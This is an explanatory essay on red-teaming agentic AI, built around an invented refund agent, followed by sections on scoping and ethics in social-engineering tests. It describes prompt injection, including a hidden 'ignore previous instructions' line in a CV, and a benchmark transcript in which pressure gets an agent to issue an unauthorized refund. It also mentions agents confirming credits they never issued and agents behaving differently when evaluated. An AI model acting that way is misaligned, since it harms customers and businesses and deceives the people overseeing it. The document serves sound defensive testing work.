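# Professional red-team methodology for agentic AI products

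## What does it mean to red-team an AI agent?

Red-teaming means testing a plan, an organization or a system by attacking it as a real adversary would, with its owner's permission. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) traces the practice from military planners, who simulated an enemy's tactics to find weak points in a strategy, to its later use in business and computer security. AI companies then adopted the term, at first mainly for testing chatbots and now also for testing AI agents. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, data and often memory, which takes actions toward a goal over several steps.

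A company that sells or uses an AI agent can hire an outside firm to attack it before and after release. This is called red-teaming, but the term doesn't fully settle what the firm will do. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) notes that people in different fields use several related testing terms as synonyms. It also cites a finding by the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University that red-teaming of generative AI is fragmented and lacks standard methods.

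### The parts of an agent

There is no consensus definition of an AI agent, as Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US standards agency NIST, gives a workable one in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). It describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools and some discretion over how to use them. CAISI limited its request to systems that can change "external state", meaning they can make lasting changes outside the agent itself. An agent that pays a shop customer's refund makes such a change, while a chatbot that only explains the refund policy does not.

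In an invented example, a software vendor sells online shops a customer-support agent, called the refund agent here. It reads email, looks up orders and issues refunds of up to $200 on its own. The parts below mostly follow IMDA's list.

| Part | What it does | In the refund agent (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Interprets text and chooses the next step | A language model that the vendor rents from a large developer |
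| Instructions | Set the agent's role and limits in ordinary language | "Help shoppers politely and follow the refund policy" |
| Tools | Let the model act on other systems | Send an email, look up an order, issue a refund |
| Permissions | Fix what each tool may see or change | Order records are read-only; the refund tool works on any order |
| Memory | Keeps information from one conversation to the next | Notes on each shopper's earlier complaints |
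| Data sources | Supply the text the agent reads as it works | Incoming email, attachments, order records, the policy page |
| Approval steps | Make the agent wait for a person | An employee approves any refund above $200 |

IMDA distinguishes two properties that these parts determine. The action-space is the range of things an agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself how to act, which depends on its instructions and how much people are involved. If the vendor adds a tool for changing delivery addresses, the action-space grows. If the shop raises the approval threshold from $200 to $2,000, autonomy grows, and the agent in use now differs slightly from the one tested last month.

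An attacker can target any part of an agentic product. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, point out that most AI systems consist of models inside many layers of ordinary software, and that attackers go for the weakest link, whether or not it is AI. But Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, complain that current red-teaming work concentrates on flaws in individual models and overlooks what happens when models, users and surroundings interact.

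### Prompt injection

The best-known attack on agents is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where an agent will read it to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model may follow that line as an instruction instead of assessing it as part of the CV.

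David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the piece in December 2025 to warn engineers against treating prompt injection like SQL injection. In SQL injection, someone types a database command into a web form, for example, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by keeping commands separate from data. A language model has no such separation. It receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's email as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can make attacks harder by marking untrusted passages or training the model to give some text priority, but David C thinks the problem may never go away completely.

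He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. A stranger can't access the shop's payment system, but the refund agent can, and anyone can email the agent. So the worst an injection can do is roughly what the attacker could do with the agent's tools. A clever email may get the model past the $200 limit if that limit is only a sentence in its instructions, but no wording will get past a limit that the payment software enforces. David C passes on a rule of thumb from the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. By that rule nobody should build the refund agent as described, since it reads strangers' email and pays out money, though doing both is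 also what makes it worth buying.

Attackers can also break into an agent system without writing a deceptive prompt. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of a support agent that sorts tickets and looks up accounts. The owner adds another company's scheduling component without reviewing its privileges. An attacker compromises that component, exploits authorization decisions that the agent stored earlier and never rechecked, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

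### Harmful answers and harmful actions

Red-teaming an AI agent means testing whether some series of inputs will make it take a harmful action, whereas testing a chatbot mostly means checking whether a prompt will produce harmful text. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that answers politely while leaking data through a tool call. A tester would have to check the agent's actions to catch the leak, because its answers would pass.

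A transcript in *TACT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that puts tool-using agents under conversational pressure, closely resembles the refund agent's situation. A shopper asks for a manual gift code as a workaround. The agent refuses, explaining that a code, coupon or gift card needs a pre-approval that the account lacks. The shopper then asks for the $129.99 refund to go onto a gift card already on file, and the agent calls the return tool and confirms. The shopper succeeded by continuing to ask, without using hidden text. *TACT-Bench* reports unauthorized actions in 17.3% of its adversarial conversations when the agent had no added defense, and in 8.4% and 6.6% under two different safeguards. It puts attacks that only stop the agent from completing what the shopper was entitled to in a separate category.

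A tester therefore has to read the payment records as well as the replies. Replies still matter because an agent can do harm with words alone. In one task from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a user asks a support agent to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer, though no connected tool can issue credits. An agent that confirms the credit anyway misleads someone about money without changing the accounts.

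*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that testers must judge an agent's whole trajectory, or series of actions, because actions that each look harmless can add up to something harmful. For example, a $190 refund is routine for the refund agent, but thirty of them to the same person in a week total $5,700, and each is too small to go to the employee who approves large refunds.

### Four kinds of test

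The shop could commission a penetration test, a red-team engagement, a benchmark or a social engineering engagement. People often use these names loosely, but each produces different evidence.

In a penetration test, testers look for as many flaws as they can find in the time available. *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, a security control reproduced by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, describes a standard method in which testers study the system with full knowledge of it, list the likely vulnerabilities, then try to exploit them, within limits of time, resources and skill. IOActive (2026), a security testing firm, says tests usually last days to weeks and the client's staff know about them. For the refund agent, a test might find that the order tool accepts any order number, the agent obeys text hidden in attachments, and the activity log stores card details. This list is very useful to the people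 who must fix the flaws, but it doesn't show whether a thief could use any of them to get the money, or whether anyone at the shop would notice.

A red-team engagement is an authorized, time-limited attempt to make a system or organization fail, using a real attacker's goal and methods. NIST's glossary entry for *red team exercise* describes the target as an organization's missions or business processes. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets out a demanding version for financial firms, with no pass or fail result. Testers attack live systems, guided by intelligence about the criminals likely to target that particular firm. Only a small control team inside the firm knows about the test, so the defenders react as they would to a real attack. Against the refund agent, the goal might be to extract $5,000 within a month without anyone raising an alarm. The testers could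 inject instructions, open fake accounts, or ignore the model and steal an employee's password. If they succeed, they show that at least one route exists and how well the shop monitors it, but they may miss many other flaws.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that when a red team finds no risks, the risks may still be high, especially if the team had little access or few resources. The outcome can also depend on who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attacks they run and whether the model has tools.

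A benchmark runs fixed cases and produces a score. AgentDojo, built by researchers at ETH Zurich, places an agent in simulated settings such as an office workspace or a bank. The agent gets a legitimate task and encounters data containing an attacker's instructions, and the benchmark records whether the agent carries them out. Because the cases stay the same, a vendor can rerun them after every change and see whether the results got worse. Real attackers, however, revise their attacks. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, CAISI describes an experiment on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. The strongest attack already in AgentDojo had an attack success rate (the share of attack goals achieved) of 11%. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model on some of the workspace tasks and tested them on tasks they had held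 back. The strongest reached 81%, and the new attacks also worked in the other three settings. The model is long out of date and little can be inferred from these figures about today's agents, but a buyer who saw only the 11% would have badly underestimated how vulnerable that agent was. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners raise another concern about simulated settings, which is that agents may behave differently during an evaluation.

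Automation has made benchmarks and red-teaming harder to tell apart. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) observes that testers now routinely use one AI model to write attacks and another to decide whether they worked. The exercise somewhat resembles red-teaming if the attacking model revises its attempts in response to the target, but it is closer to a benchmark if the model sends a stored list of prompts, even if the report calls it red-teaming.

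In a social engineering engagement, testers try to deceive an organization's staff into giving access, information or help. Red teams can use this method too, and TIBER-EU lists email, telephone and in-person ruses among the activities a test may include. On its own, such an engagement shows how well people and procedures resist deception. At the shop, a tester might phone the employee who approves large refunds and pose as a manager in a hurry. The call would test the agentic product, because that employee is one of its safeguards, but it wouldn't test the model. A red team can also test the model and the employee together. A tester posing as a shopper could persuade the agent with a false story, and the agent's tidy summary could then persuade the employee.

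### The parties to a test

*Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) begins with a case in which an organization wants to deploy an agent for email or payments and its security team wants red-teamers to probe it first. Commercial agents usually involve more parties. For the refund agent, the product vendor wrote the instructions and assembled the system. The model developer trained the model and can replace it with a newer version. Tool providers, here an email host and a payment processor, run the machines on which the agent acts. The shop is the vendor's customer; it chose the permissions and owns the order records. The testing firm could be working for either the vendor or the shop.

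A test can also involve shoppers who have signed nothing. They write to the agent without knowing that a test is in progress, and the records it reads contain their names and orders. In its request for information, CAISI asks about people who deal with an agent without being its users. It also asks what documentation model developers could give the companies that build on their models. No single party sees the whole product. For example, the vendor may never learn that a particular shop has raised its refund limit, and a test the vendor commissions on a demonstration copy would miss the change too. The rules of engagement, the signed document that sets out what testers may do, specify which of these parties must agree to a test and to which parts of it.

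### Two reports on the same agent

In this invented example, two firms test the refund agent. The first spends three days sending 2,000 prepared prompts to the model, with the refund tool disconnected for safety, and reports that the model refused 98% of them. The second spends six weeks on the live shop and extracts $3,400 in eighteen refunds, each under the limit, but never tries most of the first firm's prompts. Both firms say they "red-teamed" the agent, and both are right by current usage. A buyer can't tell from the word alone whether anyone attacked the refund tool.

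Ren and colleagues found some direct evidence of this division when they interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming of generative AI or worked close to it. Two who worked for outside contractors described a security job, which one called "simulating adversarial hackers to discover the problems in networks or systems". People inside technology companies talked more about evaluating a system's responses. One worked on a team of four at a social media platform, where each member monitored an assigned list of keywords. An outside risk expert compared red-teaming as a whole to content moderation. The sample is small, more than half of the participants had under a year's experience, and the study concerned harmful content more than agents. Still, the addition of tools and payments is unlikely to have made practitioners agree on what the job is.

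Industry guidance is broad enough to cover what both firms did. According to the landing page for the *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, security teams should test isolated model behavior, full agent workflows, dependencies between agents and real-world failure modes. The first invented firm did some testing of isolated model behavior, and the second did some testing of full workflows. On November 9, 2026, NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on agentic systems, with comments open until December 18. If testers adopt it, the two firms will at least be able to use the same names for the attacks they tried. The buyer will still have to ask which copy of the agent each firm attacked and whether the refund tool was on.

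## How do security testers scope, authorize and report an attack on people?

Companies were paying outsiders to deceive their staff well before there were AI agents to attack, and some of the people who do this work have written down how they do it. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008) covers the planning and reporting of security tests in general but has only two paragraphs on social engineering. *Pre-engagement Interactions*, a section of the Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES), describes the preparations more fully. PTES is a free guide by working testers, and no official body enforces it despite its name.

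Suppose the online shop with the refund agent wants to know whether a stranger could persuade its staff over the phone to issue a large refund. It hires a testing firm whose callers will use false names to phone the employee who approves refunds above $200, as well as her colleagues. This example is invented but follows real guidance.

### What to test, and on whom

At the scoping meeting, the firm and the shop discuss only what the firm will test. PTES leaves costs and the rules of engagement to separate meetings because mixed discussions easily become confused. Under PTES, every test should also have a goal that matters to the business. "Get a refund above $200 approved on an order that doesn't qualify" is a better goal than "Find out whether our staff can be fooled" because it tests a procedure the shop can change. The answer to the second is almost certainly yes, and the shop couldn't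 do much with it.

In the PTES questionnaire, the firm then asks whether the client has a list of email addresses and phone numbers to attack, whether testers may talk their way into a building, and how many people they would target there. For tests that involve entering a building, the firm also asks whether the guards work for another company, whether they carry weapons and whether they may use force.

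In this example, an outside call center answers the shop's phones in the evening, and the shop can't consent on the call center's behalf. PTES states that clients "do not speak for their third party providers". That passage is about hosted computer services, but the same reasoning applies to another company's employees. PTES also tells testers to confirm that the client owns every target before they attack, in case a machine belongs to a hospital or a government agency.

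*Towards a Social Engineering Test Framework*, by Kelm and Volkamer, advises companies to settle any conflict with the staff association and senior officers before testing starts, because tests of employees can be restricted by laws on workplace monitoring. PTES warns that European Union privacy law can significantly change how testers carry out a social engineering engagement.

Fixed start and end dates are there mainly to protect the firm from unpaid extra work. PTES suggests adding 20% to the estimated time for interruptions, and it has testers agree with the client on the hours of the day when they may work. The shop and the firm might end up with something like this:

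| Item | What the shop and the firm agree (invented) |
|---|---|
| Objective | Get a refund above $200 approved on an order that doesn't qualify |
| Targets | Four shop employees and the call center's evening shift, on work phones only |
| Pretexts | A manager in a hurry; a customer whose parcel never came |
| Dates | March 1 to March 12, weekdays, 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. |
| Contacts | Two shop managers and the call center's duty manager, each with two numbers that work at any hour |
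| Stop conditions | An employee becomes distressed or calls the police, or a real fraud comes to light |
| Captured data | Testers record that they could have obtained a customer's details, but keep none |

### Which lies are acceptable

A pretext is the false story a tester uses to win someone's cooperation. PTES requires the client to approve each one in writing before the test. It says many of the lures that work best for criminals, such as pornography and free gadgets, may be unacceptable in a workplace.

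Some lures are cruel. On December 14, 2020, employees of GoDaddy, a large American web-hosting company, received an email promising a $650 holiday bonus if they filled in a form by that Friday. Two days later, the company's chief security officer told about 500 of them that they had failed a phishing test and would have to retake their security training, according to The Copper Courier's *GoDaddy Employees Were Told They Were Getting a Holiday Bonus* (2020). GoDaddy had laid off or reassigned hundreds of people during the pandemic that year.

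GoDaddy apologized. Its spokesman told AFP, in a report carried by NDTV, that the test "mimicked real attempts in play today" but that the company needed to be more sensitive to its employees. The defense is partly fair, since a criminal would also promise a bonus. But an email about an expiring password could also have tested whether staff check before entering their details, without leaving anyone counting on the money for two days.

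The result is also hard to interpret. The Copper Courier doesn't report how many people received the email, so we can't calculate a failure rate. The sender's address, Happyholiday@Godaddy.com, was on the company's own domain, which removed one of the usual clues. Five hundred clicks on such an email are weaker evidence of carelessness than the same number on a clumsy one. NIST's Phish Scale is meant to measure how hard a phishing email is to detect.

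Tribune Publishing, an American newspaper owner, had made the same mistake three months earlier with a promise of $5,000 to $10,000, and it too apologized. Written approval wouldn't have prevented either case, because both companies were testing their own staff and had presumably approved the emails themselves. It would probably help more to show the pretext to someone outside the security team who knows what the staff have been through lately.

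*Refining the POINTER "Human Firewall" Pentesting Framework* (Archibald and Renaud, 2019) offers a more systematic check for small businesses. Archibald and Renaud collected techniques from researchers, hackers, industry and official bodies. These included phishing emails, cloned websites, phone calls asking for information and infected USB sticks left lying around. They compared each technique with ethical principles from the research literature and removed the techniques they judged unethical. They also reviewed 40 publications on testing people and found that few explained in much detail how to run such tests.

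### Permission, and an arrest in Iowa

Before any calls begin, the shop signs what PTES calls a Permission to Test. It sets out the scope, records that the shop knows what the testers will do, and frees the testers from liability if a system crashes. Testers who enter buildings also carry an authorization letter to show anyone who stops them. NIST advises clients to make sure that security guards know how to verify these testers, through a contact person or documents. Dimkov and Pieters (2011) warned in *Physical Penetration Testing* that entering restricted places and dealing directly with employees has legal, safety and ethical implications.

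In September 2019, security testers Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn went to jail in Iowa even though they had a contract, a letter and a list of contacts. The Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, had hired their employer, Coalfire, to test its computer systems and buildings. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020), the terms allowed them to impersonate staff and contractors, use false pretenses to get in and follow employees through doors, but not to tamper with alarms or force doors open.

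In the early hours of September 11, De Mercurio and Wynn found a door of the Dallas County Courthouse unlocked. They closed it, let it lock, and reopened it by slipping a plastic cutting board through the crack. An alarm went off, and they waited for the police, as their procedure required. The deputies read the letter, called some of the officials on it and seemed satisfied. According to *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026), the officers told them they were free to go.

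Then the county sheriff, Chad Leonard, arrived. He considered the use of a tool on the door a forced entry and accused the men of trying to turn off the alarm, which Coalfire denied. One official listed on the letter didn't answer the phone. Another said he didn't believe the men had permission for physical break-ins. Leonard had them arrested. They faced felony charges of burglary and possessing burglary tools, and spent nearly 24 hours in custody before their release on $100,000 bail.

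The contract's ambiguous wording was partly to blame. A law firm that the court officials hired to investigate found misunderstandings over whether it allowed physical testing after business hours (Associated Press, 2019). The testers maintain that the client specifically asked for covert entry after hours. But the investigators thought the greatest problem was that neither the court administrators nor Coalfire had considered the counties, which provide security for their own courthouses. The state courts appeared to have authority over security in the courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers, but it was unclear whether that authority extended to the rest of the building.

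Reason's *Brickbat* (2026) reports that Leonard insisted he controlled the courthouse and that only he could authorize such a test. Coalfire's chief executive, Tom McAndrew, told KrebsOnSecurity that his company hadn't known that the state owned some things there and the county owned others. The client had therefore authorized a test of a building it only partly controlled. By contrast, the testers say that a state trooper came across them at the Judicial Branch's own building, verified their authorization and let them continue, although the Associated Press reported at the time that they had entered that building undetected.

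Telling the sheriff beforehand would have avoided the arrest, but it could also have spoiled the test. McAndrew said the client had asked Coalfire not to alert local law enforcement. PTES offers a partial solution in its advice on emergency contacts. It notes that "the target organization may not be the customer" and recommends two technical contacts at each target organization. One informed person at the county could have vouched for the men without the deputies on duty knowing about the test. That person would also have had a chance to refuse the test, which the county never got.

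Prosecutors reduced the charges to misdemeanor trespass and dropped them on January 30, 2020. DeMercurio and Wynn sued the county and Leonard, who agreed to a $600,000 settlement on January 21, 2026. The testers' lawyer, Martin Diaz, announced it in The Civil Rights Lawyer's *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (2026) and called the affair a "turf war" between the sheriff and the state's courts. The testers see the settlement as confirmation that their work was authorized. It strongly vindicates them personally, but a payment to end a lawsuit doesn't establish who may authorize a break-in at a county courthouse.

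Diaz also complains that the Judicial Branch distanced itself from the testers after the arrest, and says the legislature had made the branch immune from suit. Testers who rely on a client's signature should therefore consider what the client will do if something goes wrong. Chris Nickerson, the founder of another testing company, put more of the blame on the industry and thought firms should teach customers about such pitfalls and ask whether the city, the state and the building's owner all agree to the test. McAndrew said the industry had no standard for these legal and contractual issues. PTES already covered third-party permission, but it focused more on internet companies than on law enforcement such as sheriffs.

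In October 2019 Iowa's chief justice responded by banning testers from physically breaking into courthouses or entering them outside business hours. He also required a lawyer to review every testing contract and the court administrator to approve each one personally, with input from sheriffs and building security. The ban rules out testing at night, when burglars tend to come, and DeMercurio and Wynn say the restrictions severely limit the only kind of testing that found the courthouses' weaknesses.

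### During the test

Once the calls begin, the testers need to know when to stop. NIST notes that a client can have a penetration test end when one more action would cause damage. Kelm and Volkamer go further and recommend running only small parts of attacks. In one of their scenarios, a tester poses as an employee organizing a social event and emails colleagues a link to a registration form. The form could collect passwords, but the tester doesn't need them because the registrations already show that people trusted the email. At the shop, the caller could hang up as soon as the employee agrees to approve the refund, and a manager who knows about the test could make sure no money leaves the account.

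That manager can also tell the testers if something goes wrong. Kelm and Volkamer want at least one employee to know about each attack in advance for this purpose. PTES adds that without an informed person at the target, the security team may phone every senior manager in the middle of the night about an attack that is only a test. It calls for two ways of reaching each emergency contact at any hour, and a note of whether that person has authority to discuss the test. The Iowa letter listed names and mobile numbers, but they did little good because one official didn't answer and another didn't think he had agreed to a break-in.

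Testers who succeed may gain access to private information. PTES recommends proving that access without taking the information. For example, a tester can photograph the list of files and their permissions without opening any of them, as long as the file names don't contain personal details. Medical records need particular care because the testers may have no legal right to hold them. If testers come across illegal material such as child abuse images, PTES has them notify the police before the client and take no direction from the client about it.

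The testers also encrypt their reports and clean their machines after each engagement. A phone test may leave them with recordings of employees making embarrassing mistakes, so the shop and the firm should agree beforehand on who may listen to the recordings and when the firm will delete them.

### Five requirements that conflict

Dimkov, van Cleeff and their co-authors at the University of Twente in the Netherlands tried to reduce the harm that these tests do to employees. They proposed that a good test should be realistic, respectful, reliable, repeatable and reportable. Their definitions are a little unusual:

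- **Realistic:** employees behave as they would on an ordinary day.
- **Respectful:** testers treat employees ethically and don't damage the trust between them.
- **Reliable:** the test doesn't cost employees productive work.
- **Repeatable:** if nothing has changed, the same test gives the same result again.
- **Reportable:** testers log what they do, in a form that supports useful findings.

No test can fully satisfy all five requirements. Employees act normally only if they don't know about the test, so the tester has to deceive them, which is hard to call respectful. A real thief would disturb as many employees as necessary, but a reliable test has to let most of them keep working. Logging every step improves the report but makes the tester act less like a real thief.

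Tests on people are hard to repeat because employees tell each other about them. If the shop's refund approver hears on Monday that a fake manager has been calling, the same call on Tuesday will test someone who has been warned. For this reason, Kelm and Volkamer recommend using different targets for different attacks. Testers soon run out of people in a small company, though Kelm and Volkamer point out that a real attacker would have the same problem.

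Dimkov, van Cleeff and colleagues (2010), in *Two methodologies for physical penetration testing using social engineering*, addressed the conflict with two designs, which they tried out over two years. In both, the tester tries to obtain an object from its custodian, the employee responsible for it. In the environment-focused design, the custodian knows about the test, which measures how well the building and the other employees protect the object. In the custodian-focused design, the custodian doesn't know, which makes the test more realistic but means the tester must deceive one more person, who must later be reassured.

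*Stealing for science* (2012), a news report, describes an experiment from Dimkov's doctoral research. He lent laptops to thirty randomly chosen university employees, supposedly for a user survey, and then asked students to steal the laptops. The students took thirty laptops and found it fairly easy. The employees were deceived twice, first about the loan and then by the students.

### What goes in the report

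After the test, the firm writes a report that describes the weaknesses it found, rates the risk of each and advises the client on how to reduce it. For a social engineering test, NIST says the report should include the tactics that failed as well as those that worked, so that the client can adjust its training. Suppose the firm made eight calls to the shop and three led to an approved refund. In all three, the caller claimed to be a manager. Whenever the employee offered to call back on the number in the staff directory, the caller gave up. The shop learns from the failed calls that offering to call back stopped the caller, and it can now make calling back a rule.

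A good report also lists what the firm didn't test. For instance, if the firm made no evening calls because the call center refused permission, the shop should know that its evening procedures remain untested. OSSTMM, another open testing manual, has its own rules for reporting such gaps.

The report shouldn't name the three people who approved the refunds. NIST warns that targeting individuals can embarrass them, and says organizations should use the results to improve their security, "not to single out individuals". An employee who expects a reprimand for being fooled may also keep quiet the next time, when the caller is a real criminal and an early warning could still stop the payment.

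Leaving names out of a report doesn't always protect people. If only one employee at the shop approves large refunds, her colleagues will know who "the approver" is. The firm can describe the missing call-back rule as the fault, since that is what the shop can fix, and someone can speak to the employee before the report goes around. GoDaddy's follow-up email handled this badly because it opened by telling people that they had failed.

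### Should testers deceive staff at all?

In *Don't include social engineering in penetration tests* (2017), the programmer Jacob Kaplan-Moss argues that clients should forbid testers from targeting people, because attacks on people feel personal in a way that attacks on computers don't. He had seen employees who clicked on test emails receive formal reprimands or lose privileges, and one was publicly scolded at a company meeting.

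Some testers behaved worse. Kaplan-Moss describes testers who threatened support staff, and one who broke an engineer's car window to steal a laptop. Another followed a woman home about half a dozen times to attack her home network. She thought she had a stalker, called the police, and later quit her job. Kaplan-Moss estimates that at least half of the social engineering tests he knew of involved borderline or plainly inappropriate behavior. This estimate relies on one person's memory, and he acknowledges that his sample may be biased, but he argues that even a rate of 5% or 10% would be too high given the benefit.

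He doesn't think the benefit is large. In his view, a penetration test is meant to produce useful fixes, and showing that employees can be deceived reveals nothing new and nothing that can be fixed. Companies usually respond with more training, which he doubts does much good.

He would simulate the deception instead. The client secretly asks one employee to play the victim. If she agrees, she gives the testers her login details, and they carry on as if they had tricked her. The security team gets, say, 24 hours to notice before the employee reports that she may have fallen for a phishing email, and the client sees how well the team responds. Nobody can blame the employee, and the company has to look at its monitoring and access controls instead of ordering more training.

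The usual reply is that attackers deceive people whether or not testers do. PTES gives this as the reason many clients ask for such tests, and NIST says the tests examine procedures as well as awareness. A simulation that starts with a stolen password can't show whether the help desk would have reset that password for a stranger. At the invented shop, it would skip the phone call the shop is worried about.

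Kaplan-Moss has the stronger argument on mass phishing tests, where the outcome is predictable and the fix is often just another training course. His case is weaker where deception would test a specific procedure the company could change, such as the refund approval. Even there, the misconduct he describes is a reason for tight rules. The shop's agreement limits testers to work phones and two approved cover stories, which would rule out all of the worst behavior he describes.

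### Tests that a regulator supervises

Tests can be controlled much more tightly when a public authority oversees them, as at European banks. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires the financial firms that regulators select to undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years, unless their regulator sets a different interval. Firms and authorities can use the European Central Bank's TIBER-EU framework to carry out these tests.

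DORA addresses the problem that Coalfire faced. The regulator validates the scope before the test. If the scope includes systems run by an outside technology supplier, the bank must take the steps needed to ensure that the supplier takes part, and the bank remains responsible for following the rules. The control team, the few people inside the bank who know about the test, can halt it if it becomes dangerous. They have the same role as the shop's informed manager, but the regulator also follows the test from outside.

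Under DORA, testers must also be reputable, have expertise in threat intelligence and red-teaming, and either be certified by an accreditation body or follow a formal code of conduct. They need professional indemnity insurance that covers misconduct and negligence, and an independent assurance or audit report on how they manage the risks of testing. The largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, can't use their own staff as testers. Other firms can, but they must bring in outside testers for every third test.

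The original 2018 TIBER-EU framework also listed methods that contracts should rule out. Testers may not destroy equipment, change data in an uncontrolled way or endanger critical services. They may not blackmail, threaten or bribe employees, even though a determined criminal might do all three. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an account that a real attacker might have obtained with more time. A leg-up resembles Kaplan-Moss's simulated victim, except that the testers may have tried deception first.

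Afterwards the testers report their attacks and the defenders report what they noticed. The two sides review the test together, and the bank draws up a plan to fix the weaknesses. The authority then issues an attestation that the test followed DORA's requirements, so that regulators in other EU countries can accept the test without making the bank repeat it. A bank can receive the attestation even if the testers reached every target, because it certifies how the test was done, not how strong the bank's defenses are.

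## Is agent red-teaming a branch of security testing or a new discipline?

If testing an AI agent is a kind of security testing, most of the rules for scoping, permission and reporting already exist, and testers only have to adapt them. If it is a new discipline, those rules may miss some of the most important failures. The online shop has to answer this question, at least implicitly, when it decides whom to hire to test its refund agent.

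CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, treats it as a branch of existing testing. Its *AI Red Teaming* (2024) describes the practice as a subset of the testing and evaluation that engineers have applied to software for more than four decades, and warns AI evaluators against reinventing existing methods. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a proposal for public red-teaming, calls the practice a "dynamic new discipline" but places it within the same field of testing and concedes that it lacks a coherent theory. The two positions are therefore closer than their labels suggest, and the real dispute is over what a security tester would fail to look for.

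### The case for a branch

Sinha and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, argue that AI red-teaming is a specialized form of what security red teams already do. Their main reason is that attackers take the weakest path, whether or not it runs through the model, so a team that can attack only the model or only the ordinary software isn't imitating a real attacker. Security testers have also extended their methods to earlier new technologies, including the internet and cloud services.

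Components that are each secure can also be unsafe together. The refund agent is an example, because it both reads strangers' email and pays out money. The right controls can keep a system secure even if one of its components is not, and a limit enforced by the payment software would be such a control for the refund agent.

Sinha and colleagues charted which stages of an engagement appear in 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cyber red-teaming, to show how little the two groups overlap. The papers came from a review that several of the team had written earlier. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, and none of the cyber papers did. None of the AI papers reported pre-engagement work, when testers and client agree on scope and permission. None reported scanning the system, analyzing its vulnerabilities or exploiting its ordinary software.

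This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a paper about attacking a model is almost by definition an AI paper, so the first contrast was nearly guaranteed. The counts also cover only what researchers publish, and a firm hired to attack a client's agent presumably agrees on a scope even if nobody writes an article about it. The missing stages do suggest that researchers seldom ask who would mount an attack and why. Sinha and colleagues cite criticism that research on jailbreaks, which make a model produce forbidden text, ignores whether an attacker could find the same text with a web search. But the counts don't show whether a merged team would find more flaws than two separate ones.

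Security testing also has settled expectations about what the two sides owe each other. Sinha and colleagues set them out in pairs:

| Matter | Host organization | Red team |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of engagement | States the scope, the likely attackers, the outcomes it wants and the evidence it needs | Advises from experience, puts the host's goals first, and follows the rules and the chosen threat model |
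| Legal protection | Grants reasonable protection to good-faith testers | Tests in good faith and stays within the agreed bounds |
| Publication | Sets a disclosure policy and allows publication after a grace period | Reports flaws as the policy requires |
| Coordinating disclosure | Settles whose job this is, does it if the job is its own, and keeps the testers informed | Does it if the job is its own, and otherwise considers asking about progress |

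AI testers could adopt these duties almost unchanged, but the table covers only two parties, and the refund agent involves at least five. In Iowa, the trouble came from the county, which the table would not have covered. The shop and its testing firm could perform every duty listed and still attack a model whose developer had not agreed to anything.

### The case for a new discipline

Supporters of a separate discipline argue that AI systems are fundamentally different from ordinary software. According to Sinha and colleagues, some want separate centers for coordinating the disclosure of AI flaws, and separate bounty programs, with their own rules, that pay outsiders for finding flaws. Others fear that treating AI red-teaming as part of cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing fast. Sinha and colleagues reject the case for a separate discipline, but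 their paper supplies much of the evidence for it.

AI failures are probabilistic. An ordinary software flaw tends to come from one mistake, such as a wrongly set permission, and attackers can usually exploit it every time. An attack on a language model may fail nine times and succeed on the tenth. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an attack on ChatGPT that worked in half of the tests, so a tester who tried it once had an even chance of missing it. An attack that works once in a hundred attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 independent attempts, and an attacker can make that many because emailing the refund agent is free.

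When an attack works, testers often struggle to find out why. Nobody can point to the part of a model that made it pay, whereas a programmer can usually find the faulty line of code in ordinary software. The tester therefore can't easily predict which other wordings would succeed. Sinha and colleagues reply that some ordinary software is opaque too, such as a closed product whose code testers never see.

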